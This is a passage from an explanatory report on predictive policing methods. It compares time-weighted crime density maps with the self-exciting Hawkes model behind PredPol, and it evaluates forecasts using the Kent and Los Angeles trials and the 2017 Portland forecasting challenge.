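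| 365-day window | 183 | 365 |
| Philadelphia, at the start of 2009 | 391 | 852 |

Methods that give recent crimes more weight can have short or long effective windows. ProMap with ages in weeks uses about as much information as a 40-day window with equal weights. Measuring ages in days would cut its effective number of crimes by more than half. The Philadelphia weights also fade, but they are close to equal weights over a little more than two years.

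Two methods that match in this way can still distribute the weight differently. A 30-day window gives crimes from the past week 23 percent of the total weight, while the matching exponential weights give them 37 percent and give crimes more than 30 days old 14 percent.

### An example with three cells

Differences like these can change which cell gets the patrol. In a new made-up case, without any smoothing over space, each crime counts only in its own cell:

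- Cell A had 24 crimes in the past year, one every 15 days. The latest two are 7.5 and 22.5 days old.
- Cell B had four. Three are 1, 3 and 6 days old, and the other is more than three months old.
- Cell C had six. Four are 18, 21, 25 and 28 days old, and the other two are more than three months old.

| Rule | A | B | C | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 365-day window | 24 | 4 | 6 | A |
| 30-day window | 2 | 3 | 4 | C |
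| 7-day window | 0 | 3 | 0 | B |
| Exponential, mean 7 days | 0.39 | 1.94 | 0.17 | B |
| Exponential, mean 15 days | 0.96 | 2.42 | 0.89 | B |
| ProMap formula, age in weeks | 1.00 | 2.11 | 0.95 | B |

(The exponential and ProMap scores are sums of weights before rescaling, and readers should compare them only within a row.)

Each cell ranks first under at least one of these rules. When crime comes at a steady rate, the 30-day window and the exponential weights with a mean of 15 days have the same average age and effective number. They give different rankings here because crime in B and C was not steady. The window counts C's 28-day-old crime as much as B's from yesterday, while the exponential weights count C's about a sixth as much as B's.

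C can also lose its lead without any new crime. If nobody commits a crime in any of the three cells for six days, two of C's crimes become more than 30 days old, its count drops to two, and B moves into first place. With exponential weights, each day without crime multiplies every score by the same factor, so the order of the cells changes only when a new crime occurs. None of the other weights discussed here have this property. ProMap's weights, for example, fall quickly at first and slowly later, so one cell can overtake another simply because time passes.

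As the mean of the exponential weights rises, B stays first until the mean reaches about six weeks, when A overtakes it. C never ranks first. The mean therefore sets both how quickly the extra risk after a crime wears off and how much a long record of crime should count. Raising it keeps more of the evidence that A has a crime every 15 days, most of which a low mean discards, but flattens B's recent burst. Mohler and colleagues describe this use of one setting for both judgements as the main difference between ProMap-style maps and the model behind PredPol, which estimates a separate background rate for each cell.

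### Porter and Reich's test on 590 crime series

Porter and Reich compared equal and fading weights on a narrower task, predicting where an offender's next crime would occur. They used crime series from Baltimore County, Maryland, the suburban and rural area around the city of Baltimore. Police had linked the crimes in each series to one offender. After removing series that shared more than half their crimes with another, the researchers had 590 series with 4,151 crimes from 1999 to 2011. Of these series, 299 were break-ins, 194 robberies, 35 vehicle thefts and 62 mixed.

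They predicted the fourth crime in each series and every later one, using only earlier crimes that were at least a day old, to allow time for a report to reach an analyst. They used a Gaussian kernel and tried six bandwidths from 100 metres to 2 kilometres. They weighted earlier crimes by age, using exponential weights with means from 3 to 100 days, and also tried counting only the latest crime and counting all earlier crimes equally, which made 60 combinations of bandwidth and weighting. To score a map, they started from its highest point and worked down until they had covered the place where the next crime happened. A smaller covered area meant a better prediction.

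For break-ins, the typical (median) areas in square kilometres at two of the bandwidths were:

| Time weights | 200 m bandwidth | 600 m bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Latest crime only | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| Exponential, mean 3 days | 8.1 | 12.1 |
| Exponential, mean 7 days | 6.8 | 8.5 |
| Exponential, mean 21 days | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Exponential, mean 60 days | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| All earlier crimes equal | 6.4 | 6.5 |

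Weights that faded very fast did badly. Weights that faded more slowly did about as well as equal weights, and at best slightly better. A bandwidth of 600 metres and a mean of 60 days gave the smallest median area of all 60 combinations, 6.1 square kilometres. Long means and narrow bandwidths also worked best for robbery and vehicle theft.

The best combination varied a lot from one break-in to the next. In hindsight, it counted only the latest crime 28 percent of the time and weighted all crimes equally 20 percent of the time. Sometimes the offender struck next to the previous target, and sometimes the older targets were just as good a guide. An analyst can't know in advance which combination will work best, but using the same one every time loses only a little accuracy. If police watched 10 square kilometres, the best single combination would cover 65 percent of the next break-ins, against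 69 percent with hindsight. For vehicle theft, the figure was only 37 percent even with hindsight.

Porter and Reich also tried a recommendation from earlier work, which sets the bandwidth from the distances between the crimes in a series and weights each crime by the number of days since the series began. It did worse than most of the fixed combinations. With the same bandwidth but equal weights, it did as well as the best of them. Porter and Reich still saw some support in their results for the idea that burglars forage, because fading weights helped a little, but they state that this was not a formal test.

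This does not show that a city map should weight its crimes equally. In 505 of the 590 series, the researchers made predictions from only three to five earlier crimes. With a mean of three days, nearly all the weight often falls on the last burglary, and the map is little more than a circle around it. Baton Rouge, by contrast, had almost ten burglaries a day, so even a 30-day window holds nearly 300, although they are thinly spread over the city's cells. The Baltimore County series also covered at most a year, and many were much shorter, so the test did not compare last week's crimes with a full year of a city's records.

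The test also differs from a city map in the offenders it covers, because every prediction was about someone who went on to commit another crime. A city map includes some old burglaries by people who have since gone to prison, moved away or stopped. Those records lose value in a way the test could not measure, which favours fading weights. But a street that attracts one burglar after another shows up on a city map and not in any one burglar's series, which favours a long record with fairly equal weights. Inferring how individual offenders behave from area-wide data is just as unreliable, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their data on burglaries in part of Liverpool do not directly test any particular offender's behaviour.

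The series are biased because they come from arrests. They probably lack some of each offender's crimes, and burglars who were never caught may choose their targets differently. The search areas are also much larger than the areas marked for patrol. Six square kilometres is about 270 cells measuring 150 metres on each side, while the twenty boxes in each Los Angeles division covered less than half a square kilometre. A time weight that makes little difference to a search of that size could still change which twenty cells rank highest.

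## The self-exciting model behind PredPol

A self-exciting model scores each place by adding boosts from past crimes to the place's background crime rate. Statisticians also call it a Hawkes process, and seismologists call their version the epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model.

Mohler, Short and colleagues, in *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime* (2011), applied this model to burglary after noticing the same pattern in both kinds of data. In Southern California, an earthquake made another one within 110 kilometres more likely over the following days. In the San Fernando Valley, a part of Los Angeles, the same was true of burglaries within 200 metres of each other. Their model is

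$$\lambda(t,x,y) = \nu(t)\,\mu(x,y) + \sum_{k:\,t_k<t} g(t-t_k,\; x-x_k,\; y-y_k)$$

λ is the expected rate of burglary at time *t* and place (*x*, *y*). The first term is the background rate, where μ describes how risk varies across the map and ν describes how it rises and falls across the whole area with the season, the weather or the day of the week. The second term adds a boost *g* for each earlier burglary *k*, depending on how long ago and how far away it was. Seismologists give larger earthquakes larger boosts, but this model uses the same *g* for every burglary.

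Seismologists took decades to settle on a shape for *g*, so the researchers fitted it to the data. They estimated that, of 5,376 burglaries in 2004 and 2005, 706 (13.1 percent) had been triggered by earlier burglaries. About 63 percent of these were at the same house as the earlier burglary. The increase in risk reached 50 to 100 metres from the first house, mostly along the streets.

The boost was highest in the first day or two, probably because some burglars hit several neighbouring houses in one spree, and it rose again slightly at about seven days. After seven to ten days, it dropped to a moderate level and stayed there for several hundred days. With only two years of data, a boost that lasts most of a year is hard to tell apart from lasting risk at a house that attracts burglars, so some of the estimated boost may actually be lasting risk.

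### The 2015 formula

For the police trials, Mohler and colleagues used a simpler model, which they published in 2015. It divides the map into cells and calculates the rate in cell *n* as

$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{i:\,t_i<t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t-t_i)}$$

- λ<sub>n</sub>(*t*) is the expected number of crimes per day in the cell at time *t*.
- μ<sub>n</sub> is the cell's background rate, also in crimes per day.
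- *t* − *t<sub>i</sub>* is the age in days of past crime *i* in the same cell.
- θ (theta) is the average number of further crimes that each crime triggers directly.
- ω (omega) sets how fast the boost fades. The mean delay between a crime and the crimes it triggers is 1/ω days.

Each boost is the exponential weight from the density maps, with 1/ω in place of τ, multiplied by θω. Multiplying by ω makes each boost add up to θ crimes, however quickly it fades. If θ is 0.2 and the mean delay, 1/ω, is seven days, a burglary adds about 0.029 crimes a day to its cell at first and about half that after five days. Each cell has its own μ, but all cells share the same θ and ω.

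### Parents and offspring

The model describes crime as a set of family trees. Background crimes occur independently of earlier ones at rate μ. Each crime, background or triggered, then directly triggers a random number of further crimes, with mean θ.

Suppose θ is 0.2. A hundred background crimes then trigger 20 more on average, those trigger 4, those trigger 0.8, and so on, for a total of 125. In general, the expected total is the number of background crimes divided by (1 − θ). θ has to stay below 1 for this total to be finite. If θ were 1.1, the hundred would trigger 110, then 121, then 133, and crime would grow without limit. If θ were exactly 1, each generation would average 100 crimes, so the expected total would still have no limit.

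In the same example, 25 of the 125 crimes, or 20 percent, are offspring, so θ is also the share of all crimes that earlier crimes triggered. In *Flexible and Scalable Bayesian Modelling of Spatio-Temporal Hawkes Processes*, Liu, Miscouridou and Sulem (2026) used the relationship between background events, θ and total events to check their own version of the model. For Chicago shootings in 2022, they estimated 1,398 background events and a θ of 0.324, which implies about 2,070 shootings, compared with the 2,124 the city recorded.

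### How the software fits the model

If police knew which crimes had triggered which, anyone could calculate θ by counting. If they knew θ, ω and every μ, they could work out which crimes were probably triggered. They know neither, so the software alternates between the two problems:

1. It starts with a guess for θ, ω and each cell's μ.
2. For each crime, it calculates the rate in that cell just before the crime happened, and splits the rate into the background and the boost from each earlier crime. Each part's share of the total is the probability that the crime came from that source.
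3. It re-estimates the settings from these probabilities. The new θ is the sum of all the triggering probabilities divided by the number of crimes. The new mean delay is the average gap between possible parents and offspring, weighted by how probable each link is. The new μ for a cell is the sum of its background probabilities divided by the number of days.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the numbers barely change.

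Cell B from the earlier example had crimes 1, 3 and 6 days ago, and one much older. With a θ of 0.2, a mean delay of seven days and a μ of 0.0088 crimes a day, the second step gives about a one-fifth chance that yesterday's crime was a background crime, slightly under a third that the six-day-old crime triggered it, and nearly a half that the three-day-old one did. The software keeps all three possibilities by counting the crime as a fifth of a background crime and four-fifths of an offspring.

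This procedure, called expectation-maximisation, can settle on an answer that is better than any similar one but not the best overall. It can also be slow, since every crime is a possible parent of every later one. The 5,376 burglaries in the 2011 study had about 14.5 million possible explanations in total, so the researchers worked from a random sample in each round. The 2015 form needs to compare only crimes in the same cell. For models that must compare all pairs, *Massively Parallel Exact Inference for Hawkes Processes* (2026) shows how to split exact fitting into parts that run at the same time.

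In the Los Angeles trials, the software repeated this fit every morning and ranked the cells by λ. In two of the three divisions, it made the maps for both the day and night shifts at five in the morning, so a burglary at ten that morning could not affect that evening's patrols. The formula has no term for the time of day, so unless the software fitted day and night crimes separately, it would have picked nearly the same twenty cells for both shifts.

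### What θ does to the three cells

The three made-up cells from the density maps show how much a cell's score depends on θ. A had a steady 24 crimes over the year, B had four, mostly in the past week, and C had six, mostly in the past month. This example assumes a mean delay of seven days. Since a share (1 − θ) of all crimes is background, a simple estimate of each cell's μ is (1 − θ) times its yearly count, divided by 365. The scores below are in expected crimes per 100 days.

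| θ | A | B | C | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 | A |
| 0.1 | 6.5 | 3.8 | 1.7 | A |
| 0.2 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 1.8 | A and B about level |
| 0.3 | 6.3 | 9.1 | 1.9 | B |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 14.4 | 2.1 | B |

With θ at zero, the model is a map of yearly counts. A ranks first until θ reaches about 0.2, and B ranks first above that. The fitted θ therefore determines whether the model acts like a map of long-run crime or of recent crime. A's score hardly changes as θ rises, because its crimes come so regularly that the boosts replace almost exactly what the background loses.

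B's lead is also temporary. With θ at 0.3 and no new crimes in any of the cells, A would overtake B after about four days. This change in order can't happen with exponential weights alone.

The actual fit is less favourable to B than the simple estimate of μ. It counts B's crimes of 1 and 3 days ago mostly as offspring, which lowers B's background rate, and counts A's widely spaced crimes mostly as background. With θ and ω fixed and each cell's μ fitted in full, B ranks first only if θ is at least about 0.25.

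The switching point also depends on how fast the boost fades. With the same simple estimate of μ, B needs a θ above about 0.13 if the mean delay is three days and about 0.36 if it is 15 days.

### Fitted values of θ

Published estimates of θ for burglary fall on both sides of 0.2. The San Fernando Valley study's 13.1 percent corresponds to a θ of about 0.13. Liu and colleagues found 0.21 for break-ins in Vancouver in 2013, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.18 to 0.25. These figures are not strictly comparable with each other or with the 2015 formula, because the models differ. The Vancouver model includes only boosts within about three weeks and a few hundred metres.

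Estimates can also vary widely within one city. Olinde and Short, in *A Self-limiting Hawkes Process*, fitted the exponential form separately to burglaries in ten high-crime squares of Chicago, each about 460 metres wide, using records that began in 2001. θ ranged from 0.05 to 0.60. The mean delay rose with θ almost without exception, from about two hours in the square with the lowest θ to 49 days in the square with the highest.

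A θ of 0.60 may partly reflect slow changes in a neighbourhood rather than burglaries triggering more burglaries. The model holds the background constant, so it can only fit a few years of high burglary in a square with more and longer boosts. A high θ with a slow fade also doesn't make the model rank squares like a map of recent crimes. With a mean delay of 49 days, A would rank above B at any θ. We need both θ and the mean delay to know how the model treats old crimes, and the trial paper reports neither for Los Angeles or Kent.

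Neither the ordinary model nor Olinde and Short's modified version passed a standard test of fit in any of the ten squares. Olinde and Short suggest that the exponential curve may be the cause, since the 2011 study found a spike followed by a long plateau, and a single exponential curve can match either one but not both.

Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, argue that choosing this model builds the near-repeat theory into the forecasts. They are partly right, because the formula lets a recent crime raise a cell's risk but never lower it, even if the burglar is now in custody or the neighbours have all bought better locks. But the increase can be negligible, because fitting the model to the data can give a θ close to zero if recent crimes don't help explain later ones.

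### Boosts that cross cell borders

In the 2015 form, a burglary raises only its own cell's score. This loses some of the near-repeat pattern, because houses just across the cell's edge get no boost even if the burglary was ten metres from that edge. Suppose burglaries fall at random within 150-metre cells and the streets run parallel to the cells' sides. A second burglary 50 metres along the street would then land in a different cell a third of the time, and one 100 metres along two-thirds of the time. Repeats at the same address, which made up most of the offspring in the San Fernando Valley, stay in the cell.

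In the 2011 model, each crime already raised the forecast for the surrounding area, as it does in most later versions. Mohler's 2014 version also uses other types of crime. *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017) explains that this version can let minor offences such as public drunkenness raise the forecast for serious violence. Caetano and Maheshri found no evidence in Dallas that minor crimes cause serious ones, but minor crimes can help predict serious ones without causing them.

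Spreading the boosts makes it harder to separate them from lasting risk. Reinhart and Greenhouse (2017), in *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates*, add features of each place to the background, because omitting them can make a bad location look like a chain of triggered crimes. They warn that this may have affected earlier published results, and that the problem remains when some features are unknown. Even Liu and colleagues' flexible model left some local clustering unexplained in both cities, so their values of θ may be somewhat too high.

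### Seasons and slow change

The 2015 form also drops ν(*t*), the term for busy and quiet periods. Since the data window is exactly a year, μ is an average over all the seasons. A busy season that affects every cell equally would not change the ranking of the backgrounds. But recent crimes add more boosts in a busy month while μ stays at its yearly average, so the map shifts towards the cells where those crimes happened.

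A 2019 model by Zhuang and Mateu includes a repeating cycle in the background. Liu and colleagues let the background change freely over time and space. They found that the background risk of shootings in Chicago depended mainly on location and was fairly steady over time, while the risk of break-ins in Vancouver varied more over the year. A fixed μ is therefore probably a better approximation for Chicago shootings than for Vancouver break-ins.

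### Patrols

Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that police may interrupt a chain of crimes and that the model does not account for this. The omission affects the fit as well as the forecast, because the data include only the crimes that patrols did not prevent. If officers usually arrive after the first burglary and prevent the second, the fitted θ will be too low for a street with no patrol.

To test how much this matters, Olinde and Short simulated crimes from a known θ, removed some as if police had prevented them, and fitted the ordinary model to the rest. The errors in θ and μ grew as police prevented more crime, while the estimate of how quickly boosts fade barely changed. Their own model multiplies the whole rate by

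$$e^{-\beta N(t)}$$

where *N*(*t*) is the number of crimes in the square over the past α days and β is the strength of the police response. In this model, θ can exceed 1 without crime growing forever, because more crime brings more deterrence. The best overall fit for Chicago had an α of about 1.1 days and a β of 0.03, so each crime in the past day or so lowered the rate by about 3 percent. By a standard measure that penalises extra settings, the new model was better in only four of the ten squares. It also contains no data on patrols. It infers what police did from a dip in crime after crimes, which could have other causes.

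*Optimal Intervention for Self-triggering Spatial Networks with Application to Urban Crime Analytics* (Das, Banerjee and Sun, 2025) adds patrols to the model. It treats a city as a network of areas where a crime in one can trigger crimes in another. A patrol lowers an area's background rate and cancels some of the boosts from its past crimes. The method selects the areas where a fixed patrol budget should prevent the most crime across the city, which are not always the areas with the most crime. In simulations with 200 areas, this worked better than patrolling the areas with the most past crimes or the highest background rates. The advantage was greatest when the budget covered 30 to 70 percent of the cost of patrolling everywhere.

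These results depend on how much a patrol achieves, which Das and colleagues assumed rather than measured. They also applied the method to the 21 areas of the Los Angeles police, using 1,579 crimes from one week of September 2024. The model has two weights for each pair of areas, one for triggering and one for the background, or 882 in all. With fewer than two crimes per weight, the estimates are probably too noisy to guide real patrols. Each area is a police district, far larger than a patrol cell.

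In *Crime hotspot dynamics in residential burglary models with police response* (2026), simulated police steadied the level of crime when they got crime data promptly, but crime rose and fell in cycles when the data took longer to reach them.

### Unreported crimes

Unreported crimes can also distort the fit. If a victim doesn't report the first burglary in a chain, the second has no visible parent, and the software is more likely to count it as background. Random gaps like this would tend to make θ too low. *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data* (2025) proposes a way to fit the model when such crimes are missing. It builds on a simulation of Bogotá, where reporting rates differ between districts.

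### How the commercial product differed

The company's general approach is public, but its settings are not. According to *What is the system trying to predict?*, by the US technology policy group Upturn, the product used the type, place and time of past crimes and gave newer ones more weight, as in the papers. The Los Angeles trials were limited to burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, but Upturn says the product also covered robbery, assault, battery and drug crime. There is much less evidence for the boost in most of these crimes than in burglary.

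The amount of data may also have differed. A listing by the children's charity Childhood, which seems to repeat the company's description, gives two to five years of data as the ideal for each new city, compared with 365 days in the trials. It does not specify whether all those years went into the daily scores or only into the initial training. The difference could be large, because with a five-year background, patrols would keep going to a street that had improved three years earlier.

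It is also unclear whether the product used the 2015 formula unchanged, whether its boosts crossed cell borders, whether it adjusted for seasons, or whether each crime type had its own θ. The forecasts The Markup obtained show which places the software flagged, but they are not enough to recover the formula with confidence. Semsar and colleagues therefore built their own "PredPol" from the 2015 paper for their Baltimore simulation. Their results are evidence about the published formula, and apply to the commercial software only to the extent that the company used that formula.

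## Which method forecasts more crime

To test a forecast, researchers choose cells using only past crimes, then count the later crimes inside them. They usually report the result as a hit rate, a prediction accuracy index (PAI) or both.

### Hit rate and PAI

Suppose a police force covers 100 square kilometres and picks twenty cells of 150 by 150 metres, which make up 0.45 percent of the area. Over the next month it records 200 crimes, nine of them in the chosen cells. The hit rate is 9 ÷ 200, or 4.5 percent. The PAI is 4.5 ÷ 0.45, or 10, so the chosen cells had ten times as much crime as an average piece of the area of the same size. In symbols,

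$$\text{PAI} = \frac{n/N}{a/A}$$

where *n* is the number of crimes in the chosen cells, *N* is the number in the whole area, *a* is the size of the chosen cells and *A* is the size of the whole area.

A forecaster can raise the hit rate by choosing more cells, and choosing the whole city gives 100 percent. PAI corrects for this, but it rewards very small maps. If the force kept only its two best cells and three of the nine crimes happened there, the PAI would rise to 33, even though the map would cover a third as many crimes.

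PAI also depends on where the boundary lies. If the force took over another 100 square kilometres of crime-free farmland, the same twenty cells would still have a hit rate of 4.5 percent, but their share of the area would halve, so the PAI would double to 20. This explains much of the spread in the 2015 trials by Mohler and colleagues, where the same model had a PAI of 85.2 in Maidstone, Kent, and 3.5 in the Southwest division of Los Angeles. Maidstone covers 393 square kilometres, much of it countryside, and Southwest covers 34. Even a forecast that placed every Southwest crime inside the twenty cells would have had a PAI of only 76.

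The types of crime and the length of the forecast also affect the score. *Optimal prediction threshold and spatial characteristics of burglary crime across cities* studies such differences by running the same kind of neural network on burglaries in eight cities in China, the United States and Canada. A fair comparison of two methods uses the same area, crimes, dates and number of cells. The ratio of their PAIs then equals the ratio of their hit rates, so comparing the hit rates is enough.

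### The trials in Kent and Los Angeles

Mohler and colleagues ran what they called silent tests, scoring forecasts that officers did not receive. If officers patrol where a crime is forecast, they may prevent it, which would make a good forecast look wrong.

In Kent, the test covered 58 days between January and April 2013 in two divisions, Maidstone and Sevenoaks. Officers received no forecasts, so the researchers could score every method on the same crimes. In Southwest, the test covered 234 days from May 2012 to January 2013 and ran alongside the patrol trial. Officers carried the analyst's map on 117 days and the model's map on the other 117, and each day the researchers scored the map that officers were not carrying. Afterwards, the researchers worked out how well maps that simply counted crimes from the past three or seven days would have done.

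| Division | Model | Analyst | 7-day count | 3-day count | Share of area chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 2.9% | 0.11% |
| Sevenoaks | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 0.12% |
| Southwest | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 1.8% | 1.3% |

(Hit rates for twenty cells per shift. The last column is also roughly the hit rate that random cells would have.)

The model's cells contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts' cells, and 1.6 to just under 2 times as much as the cells with the highest seven-day counts. These ratios are based on few crimes. In Maidstone, the model's cells contained 18 more crimes than the analyst's over 58 days. But the model's cells contained the most crime in all three divisions, and if the model were no better than the analyst, a lead as large as the one in Maidstone would occur only about 3 percent of the time.

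The comparison between the model and the seven-day count is weaker in Southwest, because the researchers scored the count on the analyst's days and the model on different days. If the model and the count were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap as large as Southwest's about one time in 25.

The model also forecast more crime than the analysts did on days when officers patrolled the scored cells. Across the Southwest, Foothill and North Hollywood divisions of Los Angeles, 4.2 percent of crimes happened in the model's cells on days when officers had the model's map, and 2.2 percent happened in the analysts' cells on days when officers had the analysts' map.

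The analysts' forecasts were not very hard to beat. None of the analysts did significantly better than the seven-day count, and in Southwest the count had the higher hit rate. Depending on the division, 8 to 19 percent of the analysts' boxes were in places that had no crime during the whole trial. Mohler and colleagues suggest that people may struggle to keep twenty locations in mind for every shift. Kent's one analyst had to place eighty boxes a day.

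The paper's seven authors were PredPol's two founders, three members of the company's board of advisers and two police employees. They fixed each forecast before the crimes happened, which left them less room to adjust the model than a test on old data would have. But they chose which rival maps to report, and that choice greatly affects the result.

### A longer record or better weights

The rival maps used three or seven days of crimes and the model used 365, so the model had at least 52 times as much history. Southwest had about eight of the relevant crimes a day, or 56 a week, spread over some 1,500 cells. A seven-day map therefore has few cells with two or more crimes, and most of its twenty places go to cells picked from dozens with one crime each. A year of records would contain about 2,900 crimes, enough to distinguish a cell that has a burglary every month from one that had a single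 recent burglary.

The hit rates in the table are consistent with this explanation. Going from three days to seven raised the hit rate in all three divisions, and more than doubled it in Maidstone. The model's cells also mostly stayed in the same places from day to day, as the top cells on a map of yearly counts would.

The published comparison includes only the three-day and seven-day counts. A 365-day count would have been the obvious test, and it needs no new software because the model produces a map of that count when θ is zero. Mohler and colleagues write that the model outperforms KDE, but the trials did not include a KDE map.

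The 2015 paper cites one test against long-run maps, *Marked point process hotspot maps for homicide and gun crime prediction* (Mohler, 2014). Mohler combined short-term and long-term patterns of risk in one model for Chicago. According to the 2015 paper, the model significantly outperformed long-run homicide maps.

This removes the advantage of a longer record but adds another, because Mohler's model also used many other types of crime as early signs of gun violence. Homicides are so rare that this extra information could easily account for the improvement even if the time weights contributed nothing. Inspecting the fitted model can't settle the question either, because the confounding that Reinhart and Greenhouse describe affects other crime types as well as near repeats and features of places.

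ProMap provides better evidence that time weights help. Because it drops burglaries after about two months, any lead it has over KDE is unlikely to come from a long record. *Scalable high-resolution forecasting of sparse spatiotemporal events with kernel methods* cites the results for burglary forecasts one week ahead, from the work of Johnson and colleagues:

| Share of burglaries inside | Area needed with ProMap | Area needed with KDE |
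|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% | 2% |
| 25% | 5% | 6.5% |

At the smaller area, which is closer to what police can patrol, ProMap's PAI is about one and a half times KDE's. Some of that difference may arise because ProMap also spreads each burglary over the map differently from KDE. The same paper compares these figures with its own result in Portland, Oregon, where half of its one-week forecasts had 25 percent of burglaries in 0.5 percent of the city. That comparison has the same problem as comparing PAIs from different cities.

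Camacho Doyle, Gerell and Andershed (2021), in *Exploring Violent and Property Crime Geographically*, tested plain counts of whole years of crimes on a grid of 100-metre cells in Malmö, Sweden. The counts did quite well compared with KDE for every type of crime, and the researchers conclude that police may not need KDE. Neither method gave newer crimes more weight. KDE maps of 2016 violent crime that used a quartic kernel had an average PAI of 67 when scored on 2016's crimes and 55 when scored on 2017's. Most of the concentration was still in the same places a year later, so a year-long count would have been a strong competitor in Kent and Los Angeles.

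A cleaner test would give both methods about the same amount of data, as Semsar and colleagues did in their Baltimore simulation.

### The 2017 forecasting challenge

In 2016 and 2017, the National Institute of Justice ran an open contest in Portland with up to $1.2 million in prizes. It gave contestants almost five years of records of calls to the police and asked them to forecast where the most calls would come from over periods of one week, two weeks, one month, two months and three months. Maps were due by the end of February 2017, before the forecast period began, so nobody could adjust a method to fit the actual calls. Each map had to mark between 0.17 and 0.5 percent of the city.

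There were separate prizes for burglary, car theft, street crime and all calls, and for students, small teams and large businesses. The records listed calls, not confirmed crimes. For example, the burglary category included reports of prowlers, and car theft included recovered vehicles.

*Rotational grid, PAI-maximizing crime forecasts* (Mohler and Porter, 2017) describes the entry that won nine of the twenty PAI prizes for large businesses. Mohler was still working for PredPol, but he and Porter built two new models rather than entering the 2015 formula. They chose between the models for each forecast. The table gives the better model's results when it marked 0.17 percent of the city.

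| Type of call | Inside the cells, first week | PAI | Inside the cells, three months | PAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 1 of 20 | 29.5 | 8 of 268 | 17.6 |
| Car theft | 3 of 71 | 24.9 | 55 of 805 | 40.3 |
| Street crime | 99 of 629 | 92.8 | 1,253 of 8,480 | 87.0 |
| All calls | 392 of 3,876 | 59.5 | 5,570 of 55,744 | 58.8 |

Luck decided many of the burglary prizes. A single burglary call in the right cell produced the PAI of 29.5 in the first week. In the two-week forecast, the scores of Mohler and Porter's models differed by 14.3 points because one model's cells contained one more burglary. The National Institute of Justice recorded a four-way tie among students for the one-week and two-week burglary forecasts, and eight small teams tied for one of the one-week burglary prizes.

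The second set of prizes used the prediction efficiency index, which divides the number of crimes in the chosen cells by the largest number that any cells covering the same total area could have contained. For all calls, the best entries reached almost 90 percent of that limit in the first week and 97 percent over three months. *Scalable high-resolution forecasting* concludes that a range of methods can forecast the busiest places for common crimes very accurately. For those crimes, a better way of weighting by age could add little accuracy. Forecasts of rare crimes such as burglary have far more room for improvement, but it also takes longest to find out which method forecasts them better.

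#### How the winners used older crimes

One of Mohler and Porter's two models comes close to a direct test of how much recent crimes matter. For each type of call, it gave every cell five weighted counts of past calls. The weights faded as the calls aged, at different speeds, with means of 10, 50, 100, 200 and 1,000 days. A regression then found the mix of counts that best identified the busiest cells. The table shows how much the forecast for each type of call depended on past calls of the same type.

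| Mean of the time weights | Burglary | Car theft | Street crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 50 days | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 100 days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 days | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.38 |

When the mean is 1,000 days, a burglary from a year ago counts about 70 percent as much as one from today. So for burglary and car theft, the model used past calls of the same type almost as a long-window count would. Recent calls improved the burglary forecast mainly through the counts of all calls combined, which had means of 50 and 100 days. For street crime, the model relied about equally on the last couple of months and on the long record.

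This result counts against the idea that PredPol's advantage came from following near repeats, since burglary has the strongest evidence for them and one of PredPol's founders fitted this model. But the contest's forecasts covered periods from one week to three months. A rise in risk that mostly fades within two weeks can matter for tonight's shift but add very little to a three-month total. Portland also had fewer than three burglary calls a day, and this kind of regression tends to drop one of two similar counts. A zero in the table therefore doesn't prove that recent burglaries contained no useful information.

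Mohler and Porter's other model, a random forest, averages the results of many decision trees. It used the number of crimes 0 to 2, 3 to 5, 6 to 14 and more than 14 months before the forecast. The older counts often mattered most, but they covered many more months. The random forest tended to do better than the regression with fading weights on forecasts of two and three months, and worse on shorter ones. Most of the differences were small, but they are consistent with recent crimes being useful mainly for forecasting the near future.

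Choices unrelated to time had effects of a similar size. When Mohler and Porter rotated the random forest's grid to the best angle instead of keeping it fixed, its average PAI rose from 13.6 to 18.1 for burglary and from 78.8 to 85.0 for street crime.

*Scalable high-resolution forecasting* describes a method that also won nine prizes, most of them for efficiency. The method drew a separate KDE map for each of several past periods and used the data to set each map's weight. A crime's weight could therefore rise or fall in steps with its age. Ordinary KDE is the special case with only one period. In a comparison made after the contest, the winning method did better than an ordinary KDE map with common settings 90 percent of the time, by an average of 0.16 on the efficiency index, which runs from 0 to 1. It helped most with rare crimes and short forecasts, where the ordinary map's cells sometimes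 contained no burglaries or car thefts. The ordinary map was better for burglary forecasts over two and three months.

The time periods don't fully explain this, because the team also searched for the best bandwidth, cell size, cell shape and grid angle, while the ordinary map used standard settings. The search mattered a lot for rare crimes. For one-week burglary forecasts, 44 percent of the combinations of settings the team tried scored zero. The best settings also varied from one forecast to the next, so a police force couldn't simply copy Portland's.

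#### A spreadsheet method

A force without a data science team can still combine old and recent crime data in its forecasts. In *A Theory-Driven Algorithm for Real-Time Crime Hot Spot Forecasting*, Lee, O and Eck did this in Excel. Their algorithm first finds places that are consistently hot spots, which corresponds to the flag account of lasting risk. It then uses the number of crimes in the periods just before the forecast month, which corresponds to the boost account. They report high accuracy and efficiency in Portland and Cincinnati, and suggest that researchers reconsider earlier forecasting models. Lee and O (2020) applied the same method to Colorado Springs in *Flag and boost theories for hot spot forecasting*.

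The spreadsheet method forecasts a month at a time, so it is not a direct substitute for a map made for a single shift. High accuracy also doesn't show how much the recent counts improved the forecast over the list of consistent hot spots alone. But anyone in the department can see why a place is on the map, which is hard with a random forest. If a commercial forecast can't beat the spreadsheet on a department's own records, the department has little reason to pay for it.

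### Geolitica's forecasts in Plainfield

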